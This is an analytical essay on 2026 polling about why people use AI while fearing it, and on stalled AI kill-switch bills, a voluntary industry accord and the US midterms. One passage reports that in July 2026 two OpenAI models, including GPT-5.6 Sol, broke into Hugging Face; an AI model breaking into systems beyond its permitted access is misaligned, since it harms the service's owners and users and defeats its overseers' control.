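The study found that hope and fear were most closely linked on the subject of emotional support. Some 16% of interviewees discussed it as a benefit, 12% discussed emotional dependence as a harm, and 22% raised at least one of the two, so 6% raised both (16 + 12 − 22). If the two subjects were unrelated, about 2% would have raised both. This is good evidence that the same people tend to see both sides, although they are a small share of the interviewees. The link was weakest for money, where the people who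 hoped AI would make them better off were often not the ones who feared losing work.

The study can't show how many people in general feel this way. Everyone in it already used Claude, had presumably found it useful, and volunteered for an interview, so it left out anyone too frightened to use AI. The interviewer also asked people what they hoped for and then how AI might develop in ways that went against those hopes, which encouraged them to name both a hope and a fear.

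Anthropic replies that if question order had created the pattern, it would be about equally strong on every subject, but people who mentioned a benefit were between 1.6 and 3 times as likely to mention the matching harm, depending on the subject. This answers only part of the objection, because talkative people mention more of everything, and follow-up questions could keep the conversation on a subject that someone had already raised.

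Anthropic has also surveyed the American public, including people who don't use Claude. Most respondents were eager for the benefits of AI and afraid of the disruption, and they differed mainly in how strongly they felt. The mixture of hope and fear is therefore not limited to Claude users.

### What are they afraid of?

Most of these surveys ask about worry, anger or harm without specifying the kind of harm. They count users who fear losing their jobs and users who fear that people will lose control of AI as worried, though an off switch would do little to address the fear of job loss.

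Annenberg measures several worries about AI separately. The table shows the share in each group who expected AI to have a negative impact over the next ten years.

| Expected negative impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States as a whole | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
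| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users of AI are much less pessimistic than non-users about its effects on the country and on education and skills. The two groups barely differ in their views of its effects on jobs and privacy.

Annenberg did not ask about loss of control. Quinnipiac, in its March poll, and Bentley–Gallup asked separately about jobs, and Pew asked separately about data security, but none of the three asked whether people feared being unable to stop an AI system. Rutgers came a little closer to that question, finding that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole. But someone could want people in charge of these decisions without imagining that a machine might resist being switched off.

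Anthropic's study does separate these fears, at least among Claude users, 89% of whom had some concern about AI. Concern about jobs and the economy came up in 22.3% of interviews, loss of human autonomy in 21.9%, declining skills in 16.3% and privacy in 13.1%. Only 6.7% raised existential risk, the category that includes AI becoming uncontrollable, which is the fear the shutdown bills address. The autonomy category partly overlaps with that fear, since it includes AI making decisions without oversight, but it also covers people becoming passive or having AI forced on them.

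People agree with far more fears when a pollster names them than they mention unprompted. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. If the share of Americans who had used AI was still at least 73%, as it was in March, then by the overlap formula at least 46% had both used AI and had this concern (73 + 73 − 100). The minimum is 11% if we count only those who were very concerned.

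Some of those people may have been thinking of human misuse. In the same poll, a third of Americans worried more about autonomous agents than about misuse, and this group comes closest to fearing a loss of control. Between 6% and 33% of adults are in this group and also use AI. A pollster could replace that range with a single figure by asking people whether they fear losing control of AI and publishing the answers broken down by how often they use it.

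## Why do people keep using a technology they fear?

Most Americans who use AI and expect it to do harm don't use it regularly. In a March poll for *The Economist*, YouGov (2026) asked people about their experience of AI and how they expected it to affect society.

| Experience of AI | Share of adults | Expect positive effects | Expect negative effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it regularly | 22% | 39% | 26% |
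| Have used it, but not regularly | 43% | 14% | 51% |
| Have only seen others use it | 17% | 4% | 62% |
| Have neither used it nor seen it used | 14% | 2% | 60% |

About 6% of adults are regular users who expect negative effects (26% of the 22% who use it regularly), and about 22% are occasional users who expect them (51% of the 43% who use it occasionally). The total of 28% matches the overlap that the Annenberg Public Policy Center found. Roughly four in five of these people are occasional users, so the typical person in this group uses a chatbot now and then and expects the technology to have negative effects. This is less puzzling than someone being afraid of AI and unable to stop using it, and it leaves less for theories of dependence to explain.

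### Giving it up alone changes nothing

An AI system that escaped control would endanger everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot. Someone who gives up AI loses its benefits but barely reduces that danger.

Imagine a country of a million people in which each person who uses AI gains $10 a month in saved time. Each user also causes $20 of expected harm, because their custom helps to pay for more dangerous systems, and that harm falls evenly on all million people. One resident, Maria, has these monthly payoffs:

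| | Nobody else uses AI | Everybody else uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maria uses AI | about $10 | about −$10 |
| Maria abstains | $0 | about −$20 |

Suppose Maria is $10 better off using AI whatever other people do, because she bears only a fraction of a cent of the harm she causes. But if everyone uses it, each person ends up $10 worse off than if no one did. Maria therefore has reason both to use AI and to vote for a law that stops everyone, including her, from using it.

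In general, suppose there are N people, each user gains b, and each causes a total harm of h. Using AI pays if b is greater than h/N, and a ban that applies to everyone pays if h is greater than b. Both are rational whenever

h/N < b < h

One vote rarely decides anything either, but Maria gives up little by voting, and if hers is the deciding vote, it changes everyone's behaviour. She would give up less with an off switch than with a ban, because she would lose the $10 only during a shutdown.

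If this explanation is right, people should be more willing to give up a technology when everyone else must give it up too. The best evidence concerns social media. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran real-money experiments with American college students. Their later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), reports that TikTok users would pay, on average, $55 for four weeks of access but $24 to have TikTok switched off for everyone on their campus, themselves included.

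Maria suffers the same harm whether or not she uses AI, but a student who stays off TikTok misses what everyone else is watching. Fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a product they wished would disappear. People could feel similar pressure to use AI at school or work if avoiding it makes them look slow beside those who use it.

An experiment with parents of teenagers suggests that it does. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, parents would pay over 60% more for a premium AI subscription if 80% of their child's peers used AI than if 20% did. Researchers also gave some parents information about AI's possible harm to thinking skills. Those parents became much more likely to support banning AI in schools but were no less willing to pay for the subscription, as the payoff example predicts.

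Fear of their child falling behind may not fully explain even these parents' choices. Only 20% of those who backed a ban but let their child use AI mentioned this fear, while more than 70% of parents said that using AI would help. Many may simply have thought the product was useful. The warning also concerned children's learning rather than machines that nobody can stop.

Economists have asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. Nobody seems to have also asked what they would pay, or accept, for everyone to give it up together, as researchers did in the TikTok experiment.

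### Bad for the country, less bad for me

People may also use AI because they expect the harm to fall mostly on others. Several pollsters have asked one question about AI's effects on society or the economy and another about its effects on the respondent's own life.

| Poll (2026) | Effect on | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | Society | 16% | 40% |
| | Respondent personally | 23% | 31% |
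| YouGov, 31 March to 2 April | Society | 31% | 46% |
| | Respondent's own life | 31% | 28% |
| YouGov for *The Economist*, 29 May to 1 June | The economy | 17% | 41% |
| | Respondent personally | 37% | 35% |

The middle poll gives the cleanest comparison, because YouGov used the same wording and answer options to ask about AI's effects on society and on respondents themselves. The share expecting a positive effect was 31% for both. The share expecting harm was 18 points lower for themselves than for society, and more people chose "neither" or said they weren't sure. So people expected AI to affect them less than society, but not to benefit them more. In the same poll, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% thought it would affect their own life a lot.

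The *Economist* poll is harder to interpret. It asked about the economy instead of society and offered different answer choices. Its margin of error is 3.5 points for 1,604 respondents, so 37% against 35% is a tie (The Economist/YouGov, 2026). But adults under 45 were more likely to expect a good effect on their own lives than a bad one (45% to 32%), while older adults leaned the other way (31% to 38%).

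People are more likely to say that social media has been bad for society than for their own life, and the same is true of AI. In a survey of 2,177 adults that YouGov conducted in February and March, 53% said social media had been bad for society and 30% said it had been bad for their own life. For AI, the figures were 43% and 26%. Computers showed no such pattern, with 77% calling them good for society and 72% good for their own life. People seem to think they have escaped a technology's harms mainly when they already distrust it.

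Chatbot users report personal benefits. In Pew's survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since 49% of adults used chatbots, about six in ten users thought chatbots had made them more productive. Few thought chatbots had made them happier.

This explanation can't account for people who use AI and expect it to harm them personally. Pew found that 37% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect their own lives negatively, a larger share than in any older group, even though they are among the heaviest users.

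### How many people have no choice?

Employers, schools and businesses can make AI hard to avoid. If worried people used it mainly because they had to, they would use it mostly at work and leave it alone at home.

The share of workers who say they must use AI depends on how the question is worded. In Founder Reports' *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026* (2026), 6% of 2,078 American workers were *required* to use it and 2% were forbidden to. Of 918 employed adults surveyed by Omni Calculator (2026), 22% had official tools they were *expected* to use and 42% had approved tools they could ignore. In *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), from SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, 45% of entry-level and early-career workers reported *pressure* to use AI.

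Founder Reports and Omni Calculator are commercial websites, and their figures are rough. In the Founder Reports sample, 89% had used AI for work, while about 55% of employed people in YouGov's April poll used it in their current job. A sample with so many AI users is more likely to overstate than understate how many people are required to use AI, yet only 6% said they were.

About 60% of American adults have jobs, so the 22% of workers who are expected to use AI make up about 13% of adults. Many of these workers surely don't expect AI to harm society, but even if they all did, they would be less than half of the 28% of adults who use AI and expect harm.

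People also choose to use AI in their own time. In a random-sample survey of 2,021 adults, Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) found that half of employed people who had used AI in the past week used it mainly for personal tasks. Being required to use AI may matter more for people whose employer pays for a subscription. Of these people, 76% used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 38% of people on free versions. But employers may buy subscriptions because their staff want them.

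People can refuse to use AI, and some do. In Omni Calculator's survey, 26% of workers said they avoided or refused AI without telling their manager, and the bosses who promoted it hardest were among the most likely to avoid it secretly. Their usual reason was pride in their own work, and rarely fear. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) examined 373 people in Italy who did not use chatbots. About 60% preferred not to use them or saw no use for them, and the rest had never heard of chatbots or didn't know how to use one.

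Pressure to use AI that falls short of an order is harder to measure. Gallup (2026) surveyed 23,717 employees in February and found that 41% worked for an organisation that had adopted AI. Gallup (2026) also reports that, as of May, 36% of employees in organisations that had adopted it strongly agreed that their manager supported their team's use of it. A nervous new employee may treat a manager's support as an order.

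*Augmenting Coaching with GenAI* (2025), a study of professional coaches, found that those with negative attitudes to AI used it less, but only if they thought it had had little impact so far. Among coaches who thought its impact was already large, disliking AI made no significant difference to how much they used it. Perhaps people avoid a new tool they dislike until it seems established, and then feel pressure to use it anyway. However, the study compared different coaches at one point in time and did not track changes in individual coaches.

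Outside work, some AI appears on people's screens without their asking for it. Pew found that 60% of Americans read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than the share who use chatbots, and another 10% weren't sure whether they did. There seem to be no good figures on how many students must use AI for their courses, or how many customers can reach a company only through a chatbot.

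### Afraid of a later machine

A person who asks ChatGPT for a recipe may fear a system that nobody has built yet, in which case their use of AI doesn't contradict their fear. Similarly, Lee's respondents in 1963 could hold separate beliefs about the computer as a useful tool and as an awesome thinking machine. If this explanation is right, people should rate today's AI as modest and expect a far more capable successor.

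People rate today's AI as modest in ability. In the YouGov poll that ended on 1 June, 43% said AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21% said it was about the same and 17% said it was better. But most don't seem to expect much more capable AI soon. In April, YouGov asked how AI compared with professionals at a range of tasks, both now and in ten years. The share who rated AI as better than professionals rose from 22% now to 31% in ten years for diagnosing illness, and from 14% to 22% for driving. It rose only from 12% to 14% for running a business, and fell from 47% to 45% for translation.

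These answers don't fit well with a widespread fear that machines will soon outdo people at everything. Some people may expect such machines later. In YouGov's technology survey, 46% thought a technology would probably become more intelligent than people eventually, and 19% thought one already had. The strongest version of the fear, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence, has limited support. When YouGov asked people about that claim, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed.

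In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest that a distant catastrophe doesn't move people to act partly because they avoid thinking about death, can't connect the danger with their own lives, and underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year becomes 1,024 times as large in ten years, but someone who expects the first year's increase to repeat each year will guess 11 times. That error could explain the small improvements in YouGov's April poll.

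Trippenbach and his co-authors also tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigners, and they study which messages work in order to use them.

The events of July 2026 offered a test of this explanation, because one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing model. The break-in gave people a reason to reconsider if they had felt safe with current systems because they expected the danger to come later. No pollster appears to have checked whether people who knew about the break-in used AI less afterwards.

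### How to measure mixed feelings

Some people may both like AI and fear it, and use it because they like it. A single question about whether they are for or against AI can't identify them. Psychologists therefore ask two questions, one about the good side alone and one about the bad side alone, and combine the answers. Megan Thompson, Mark Zanna and Dale Griffin published the best-known formula in 1995, and researchers usually credit it to Griffin:

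ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

P is the strength of a person's positive feelings and N is the strength of their negative ones. The first part of the formula measures how strongly the person feels on average, and the second part subtracts a penalty for feeling more strongly one way than the other.

Two hypothetical respondents rate their positive and negative feelings about AI separately, each from 0 to 4. Amal finds AI both wonderful and alarming and gives 4 for each, so her ambivalence score is (4 + 4)/2 − |4 − 4| = 4, the highest possible. Ben barely cares and gives 1 for each, so his score is (1 + 1)/2 − |1 − 1| = 1. An enthusiast with no worries, who gives 4 and 0, would score −2.

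In June, 37% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that they were equally concerned and excited about AI. Amal and Ben could both truthfully give that answer, so we can't tell how many of the 37% resemble Amal. In April, YouGov let people choose any number of words for their feelings about AI, and only 11% chose "indifferent", which suggests that few people are like Ben. The most common words were "cautious" (54%), "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%), ahead of "curious" (31%) and "hopeful" (23%). Respondents chose nearly three words on average, but they didn't necessarily have mixed feelings, since someone who chose only the first three would simply be uneasy.

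If ambivalence explains why people who fear AI keep using it, those people should score high on both P and N. Quinnipiac already asks the same respondents how excited and how concerned they are about AI, so it could calculate an ambivalence score for each person and compare it with how often they use AI.

People can grow more worried about AI even as they start to use it. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) surveyed Chinese digital painters from 2021, when their average score for using AI in creative work was 0.06, or almost never. As they began to experiment, they worried more about losing their individual style and their customers. Their average willingness to learn to use AI well fell from 2.29 to 1.73. The answers also became more spread out, so some painters had probably grown keener while others gave up on it. Painters compete directly with image generators, so their worries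 may be stronger than most users'.

### Fascination and attachment

Fear can attract people as well as repel them. Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt proposed in 2003 that awe is a response to something so vast that a person has to revise their ideas to take it in, and that a sense of threat can alter the experience. A machine that writes fluently might inspire awe. If awe kept people using AI, the most frightened people would also be among the most curious and would use it more than calmer people do.

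In the polls, regular users are the least pessimistic group about AI. Strong fascination with AI seems uncommon. In YouGov's April poll, 21% of Americans said they were impressed by advances in AI and 16% said they were excited. These answers are only a rough guide to awe, which no large survey of AI users seems to have measured.

People can become attached to a technology without fearing it. In experiments from the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. People gave kinder ratings when the questions appeared on the same computer than when they appeared on a different one, as if to spare the computer's feelings, though they denied doing so. Those computers displayed only simple text, whereas chatbots hold conversations. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported in 2024 that about two-thirds of 300 Americans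 thought ChatGPT might have at least some capacity for experience, and that people who used it more often were more inclined to think so.

Someone who regards a chatbot as a companion might keep using it while fearing AI in general, much as people distrust politicians but like their own. The GPT-4o protest showed how strong such attachments can be, but they are rare. In Pew's February survey, 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship, compared with 42% who used them to search for information. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) put companionship at 14%, but it used an opt-in panel, and such panels tend to exaggerate rare behaviour. Even in that survey, only 1% said they had formed a deep emotional bond with a chatbot, and 59% said they definitely never could.

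People can become attached to chatbots through use they did not choose. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned some participants personal topics, gave others impersonal ones and let the rest talk about anything. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations on assigned personal topics but under 10% when people chose their own topics. In the trial, this support shifted people's preferences even when they had not sought it. Attachment may therefore spread as people use chatbots more, even though it explains little of today's use.

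### Is the fear only talk?

Perhaps people tell pollsters they fear AI because it sounds responsible, and then forget about it. Researchers have argued for two decades over the "privacy paradox", a similar gap between what people say about privacy and what they do.

In a study published in 2017, Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker asked students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for their friends' email addresses. The researchers offered some students a free pizza to share with friends, and those students gave away more genuine addresses whether or not they had said they cared about privacy. One interpretation is that behaviour shows what people really want, since they can answer a survey without giving anything up.

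The American law professor Daniel Solove replied in 2021 that there is no paradox. People who hand over an email address are judging one small risk in one situation, while people who say privacy matters are judging how society should work, so the two judgements can differ without either being false. Other scholars add that people give up their data because they are resigned to losing it and see no point in refusing one company when many others already have it.

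AI users are in much the same position. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while 49% used chatbots, so at least 20% of adults did both. If Solove is right, these people may have judged that a question about gardening reveals little about them. Similarly, wanting an off switch is a view about which systems a country should allow, and using a chatbot for an hour doesn't contradict it.

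British data suggest that stated fear of AI is more than talk, at least among women, because it is connected with their use of the technology. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) analysed a government survey of 9,172 adults from 2023 and 2024. About 21% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was wider among people who worried about AI's effects on society, particularly on mental health and the environment. Among younger, digitally skilled people with high concern, it exceeded 45 percentage points, though such narrow groups contain few respondents.

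Concern about society also helped predict whether people used AI, more so for women than for men. This is another problem for the payoff example, because if people reasoned like Maria, worrying about society would not stop them using AI. Some women may avoid AI because they think using it is wrong, even when avoiding it changes nothing.

People may report their own AI use no more reliably than they report their fear. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), on AI in the workplace, cites evidence that people report up to 40% less use for themselves than for others. Some may be exaggerating their colleagues' use, but some are probably hiding their own. If worried people are more embarrassed about using AI, surveys undercount people who both fear it and use it, and part of the apparent link between worrying about AI and not using it comes from concealment.

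### What warnings change

If fear of AI is shallow, a few alarming headlines should easily change it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether such headlines about extinction distract people from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or to read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts differed in topic but not in writing quality.

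Reading about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by an average of 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point and the rest not changing.

Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points, but the smaller rise in the third experiment could have been chance. The best evidence that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, and it did not recur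 in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

A quarter of a point is a modest effect for five headlines in a row, so these beliefs can change, but not very easily. The results cover only what people believed just after reading, so they don't show how long the change lasted or whether anyone used AI less.

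The experiment with parents comes closer to measuring use because it recorded what they would pay. Their demand stayed the same even though their beliefs and politics changed. If warnings about loss of control work the same way, they will increase support for a shutdown law without driving many customers away from AI companies.

### Does using AI make people less afraid?

Like the Annenberg figures, the table at the start of this section can't show whether using AI makes people calmer about it or whether people who are already calm use it more, an effect researchers call selection.

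In that table, 51% of occasional users expected negative effects, which is closer to the 62% among people who had never tried AI than to the 26% among regular users. This suggests that a little experience is not enough to reassure people. It may take a lot of use, or people who dislike AI may try it and not come back.

Surveys of students have the same weakness. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) found that computing students who used AI more had more positive attitudes, and that those who used it for programming were slightly less sceptical and worried. The study measured use and attitudes at the same time, so it can't show which came first. The Chinese painters are a counterexample, since they used AI more over time but came to think worse of it. Across America, use also rose while attitudes worsened, but bad news about jobs and a string of incidents could have outweighed any reassurance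 people got from using AI.

To get better evidence of causation, Stephany and Duszynski matched people in the 2023 survey with similar people in the 2024 survey. Greater optimism about AI's effect on society was associated with a larger increase in use, especially among women. But the matched people were different individuals, and those who were more optimistic in 2024 may have become more optimistic because they had started using AI.

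Random assignment solves this problem. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) gave randomly chosen participants in online discussions one of four AI tools and compared their opinions of AI before and after. None of the tools significantly changed how far people agreed that AI can make discussions less polarising. A tool that suggested replies came closest, with an estimated rise of 0.23 points and a margin of error from just below zero to 0.48. However, a short session with a discussion tool gives people only limited exposure to AI, and the question had little to do with fear.

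The 28-day ChatGPT trial gave people much more exposure, but it randomised only what they talked about and whether they typed or spoke. To find out whether use reduces fear, researchers would need a similar trial in which a randomly chosen group avoids chatbots for the month. They should ask both groups about loss of control as well as jobs and privacy.

### Which explanations can the data tell apart?

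Current data suggest that neither having to use AI nor being attached to a chatbot accounts for most users who expect harm, because too few people are in either group. The British results also make it unlikely that stated fear is only talk, although they can't show that fear causes people to avoid AI.

The data can't distinguish fear for society from fear of the future, because someone who says AI will harm society may be thinking of other people, later systems or both. A pollster could separate the two with four questions, asking how AI will affect the respondent's own life and how it will affect society, both this year and ten years from now.

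Collective reasoning and shallow fear are also hard to distinguish in an ordinary poll, since a person with either could support restrictions and keep using AI. If they actually had to give up AI, someone who reasons like Maria would accept this as long as everyone else lost it too, while someone whose fear is shallow would refuse. The parents' support for a school ban suggests collective reasoning, but they gave up nothing by expressing it. An experiment like the one on TikTok, with real money and a month without chatbots for a whole campus, would be a much better test.

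## Has public opinion changed what governments do?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the shutdown bills, and the British government had rejected a proposed shutdown power. Yet in November American voters approved nearly all of about 40 local measures against data centres. In polls, more people favoured an off switch than opposed a data centre near their home, so the size of a majority can't explain which demand became law.

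### How much does AI matter to voters?

Salience is how much an issue matters to a person compared with other issues. If a voter wants an off switch for AI but chooses candidates for their views on prices, a candidate's position on AI doesn't affect that vote. If 86 of 100 voters want an off switch and 6 don't, but only two in each group would change their vote over it, a candidate gains no votes overall by siding with the majority.

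Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a presentation with polling up to March 2026, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues. The ranking probably dates from January. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year, but an issue near the bottom of a list has the most room to rise.

No later edition of that ranking seems to exist, and other polls from the autumn give figures from 3% to 56%. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an NBC News poll from October. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,765 adults that ended the day before the 3 November vote. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites the 56% figure, which comes from an exit poll, a survey of people who have just voted.

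| Poll | What voters had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October | The most important issue facing the country | 3% said AI data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 29 October to 2 November | The top issue in deciding their vote | 48% cost of living, 26% democratic norms, 13% immigration |
| Reuters/Ipsos, same survey | How important it is to limit data centres | 42% very important or the most important issue |
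| Exit poll, November | Whether AI and data centres were a factor in their vote | 56% a crucial or major factor |

The same person could give all of these answers. Someone who votes mainly on the cost of living, and blames data centres for a higher electricity bill, would name prices as the top issue and still call data centres a major factor. Reason argues that many voters think this way, and Blue Rose Research found that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat.

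Most of these questions, though, were about data centres, not about losing control of AI. Even the exit poll is unclear about which of these voters were judging. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) describes them as judging "AI data centers", while *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as judging AI *and* data centres. Only the broader wording could have picked up fear of losing control, and it would have mixed that fear with anger about power bills.

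In broader surveys, AI ranks well behind other subjects. Voters in both parties ranked the economy as their top issue (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Voters in both parties also wanted the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran (Associated Press, 2026, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*).

Mentioning AI in a poll question can also inflate concern. In March, 56% of Blue Rose Research's respondents were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned that one of them would lose a job for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because losing a job for any reason includes losing one to AI. The gap suggests that some people worry about AI mainly when a pollster brings it up.

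### Why the bills stalled

Rand Paul's objection in September stopped Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act before a vote, so nobody knows how many senators support it. Paul feared that the mandate would reach ordinary software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into a program that analyses prescriptions, A News reported. The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own 'Kill Switch'* describes pushback from both parties. Eight days after Paul's objection, House member Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*.

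Two weeks later, a Republican objection similarly stopped an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, while the Senate passed two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Blocking a change in Congress is easier than passing one, and this has hurt the AI industry too. In July 2025 senators voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Fox News reported that supporters of the ban later tried and failed to attach it to a defence bill.

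The AI Kill Switch Act has not reached the House floor. It was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu said on 9 November that Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks after an election before new members take office. Nine days later, House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post. If the bill does not pass by 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Lieu will have to reintroduce it, but by then he will help set the House's agenda.

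Supporters of regulation also disagree about what to pass. The FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, contains a rival shutdown power. Crowell & Moring explain that it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model before any harm had occurred if the model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". As introduced, the bill would also stop states from adding certain safety duties. Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Lau and colleagues write that Trahan has moved towards his position, but Obernolte has not signed on to her changes.

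Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Some influential people, including Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, reject the idea of a switch altogether. Gates wants mandatory monitoring instead and thinks the kill-switch debate shows how "nontechnical" its participants are, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.

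The large majority for an off switch gives legislators no help with any of these disputes.

### A voluntary accord

President Trump, who has encouraged the AI industry to police itself, responded to the September warnings with an agreement instead of a law. On 29 September he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, and leaves room for later regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

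The accord may have been partly a response to public alarm. It came at the end of a month of worrying polls, but also of warnings from the companies' own staff and chief executives, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Nobody can enforce the accord, so it falls well short of what Quinnipiac's respondents supported that week, which was requiring companies to meet independent safety standards.

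An accord like this could ease the pressure on Congress if most people only want someone to act. By December, the pressure had not eased. The Associated Press found several regulatory bills and drafts circulating in the Capitol, some of them bipartisan, but no consensus on which ideas should go into a final law.

### What the midterms showed

Several commentators expected AI to influence the election. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) based that forecast on a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligence. But a majority opinion changes an election result only if it changes how people vote.

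Democrats won both chambers easily. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Giella that voters had rejected "Big Tech" and that 81% had wanted candidates who support AI safety. CBS News (2026) concluded from its exit polls that voters had instead passed judgement on Trump and the economy. Both accounts could be partly true, but much more evidence supports the economic one. People who rated the economy badly voted for Democrats, and inflation had caused hardship for most voters.

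The exit polls also show that party loyalty outweighed views on data centres. CBS News reported that most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. But most Republicans opposed one too, and they still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

Ohio offers the best case for an effect. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, spent millions on advertisements that called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Brown won, and CBS News (2026) found that opponents of data centres voted for him, as did independents, younger voters and people unhappy with the economy. Many voters must belong to more than one of these groups, so the exit poll doesn't show which of their reasons mattered.

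Across the country, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so a Democrat couldn't stand out by attacking them. Or candidates in difficult races may have been more likely to try the subject. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres between January and early September, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026).

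In an exit poll commissioned by the campaign group Climate Power, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). The figure measures which party people preferred on the issue, and many of them would have voted for that party anyway.

Some candidates who campaigned on AI won. Crowell & Moring mention William Lawrence of Michigan, who built his House campaign on opposing local data centres and called for pausing AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from the same state, wants to ban superintelligence. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, won a House seat. These examples prove little without a comparison to candidates who ran on AI and lost, and Wiener's San Francisco seat was already safe for Democrats.

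The industry and its critics both paid to influence the elections. Leading the Future, a political committee opposed to strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. No study appears to have measured whether this money, or AI as an issue, changed any election result.

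The closest thing to an experiment came before the campaign, when Blue Rose Research tested more than 1,000 political videos in surveys between January 2025 and March 2026. Populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics. Its example was a promise of a guaranteed job, health care and housing for people whose work AI takes over. If AI can win votes, it may do so as an economic issue, which would give candidates little reason to talk about off switches. The tests measured support within surveys, where opponents could not respond.

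### Campaigners and protesters

Organised groups can influence a legislature even when most voters aren't paying attention. ControlAI gave Alex Sobel legal text for his proposals, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The government still rejected both of Sobel's measures, which suggests that ControlAI has had more influence over what Parliament discusses than over what ministers do.

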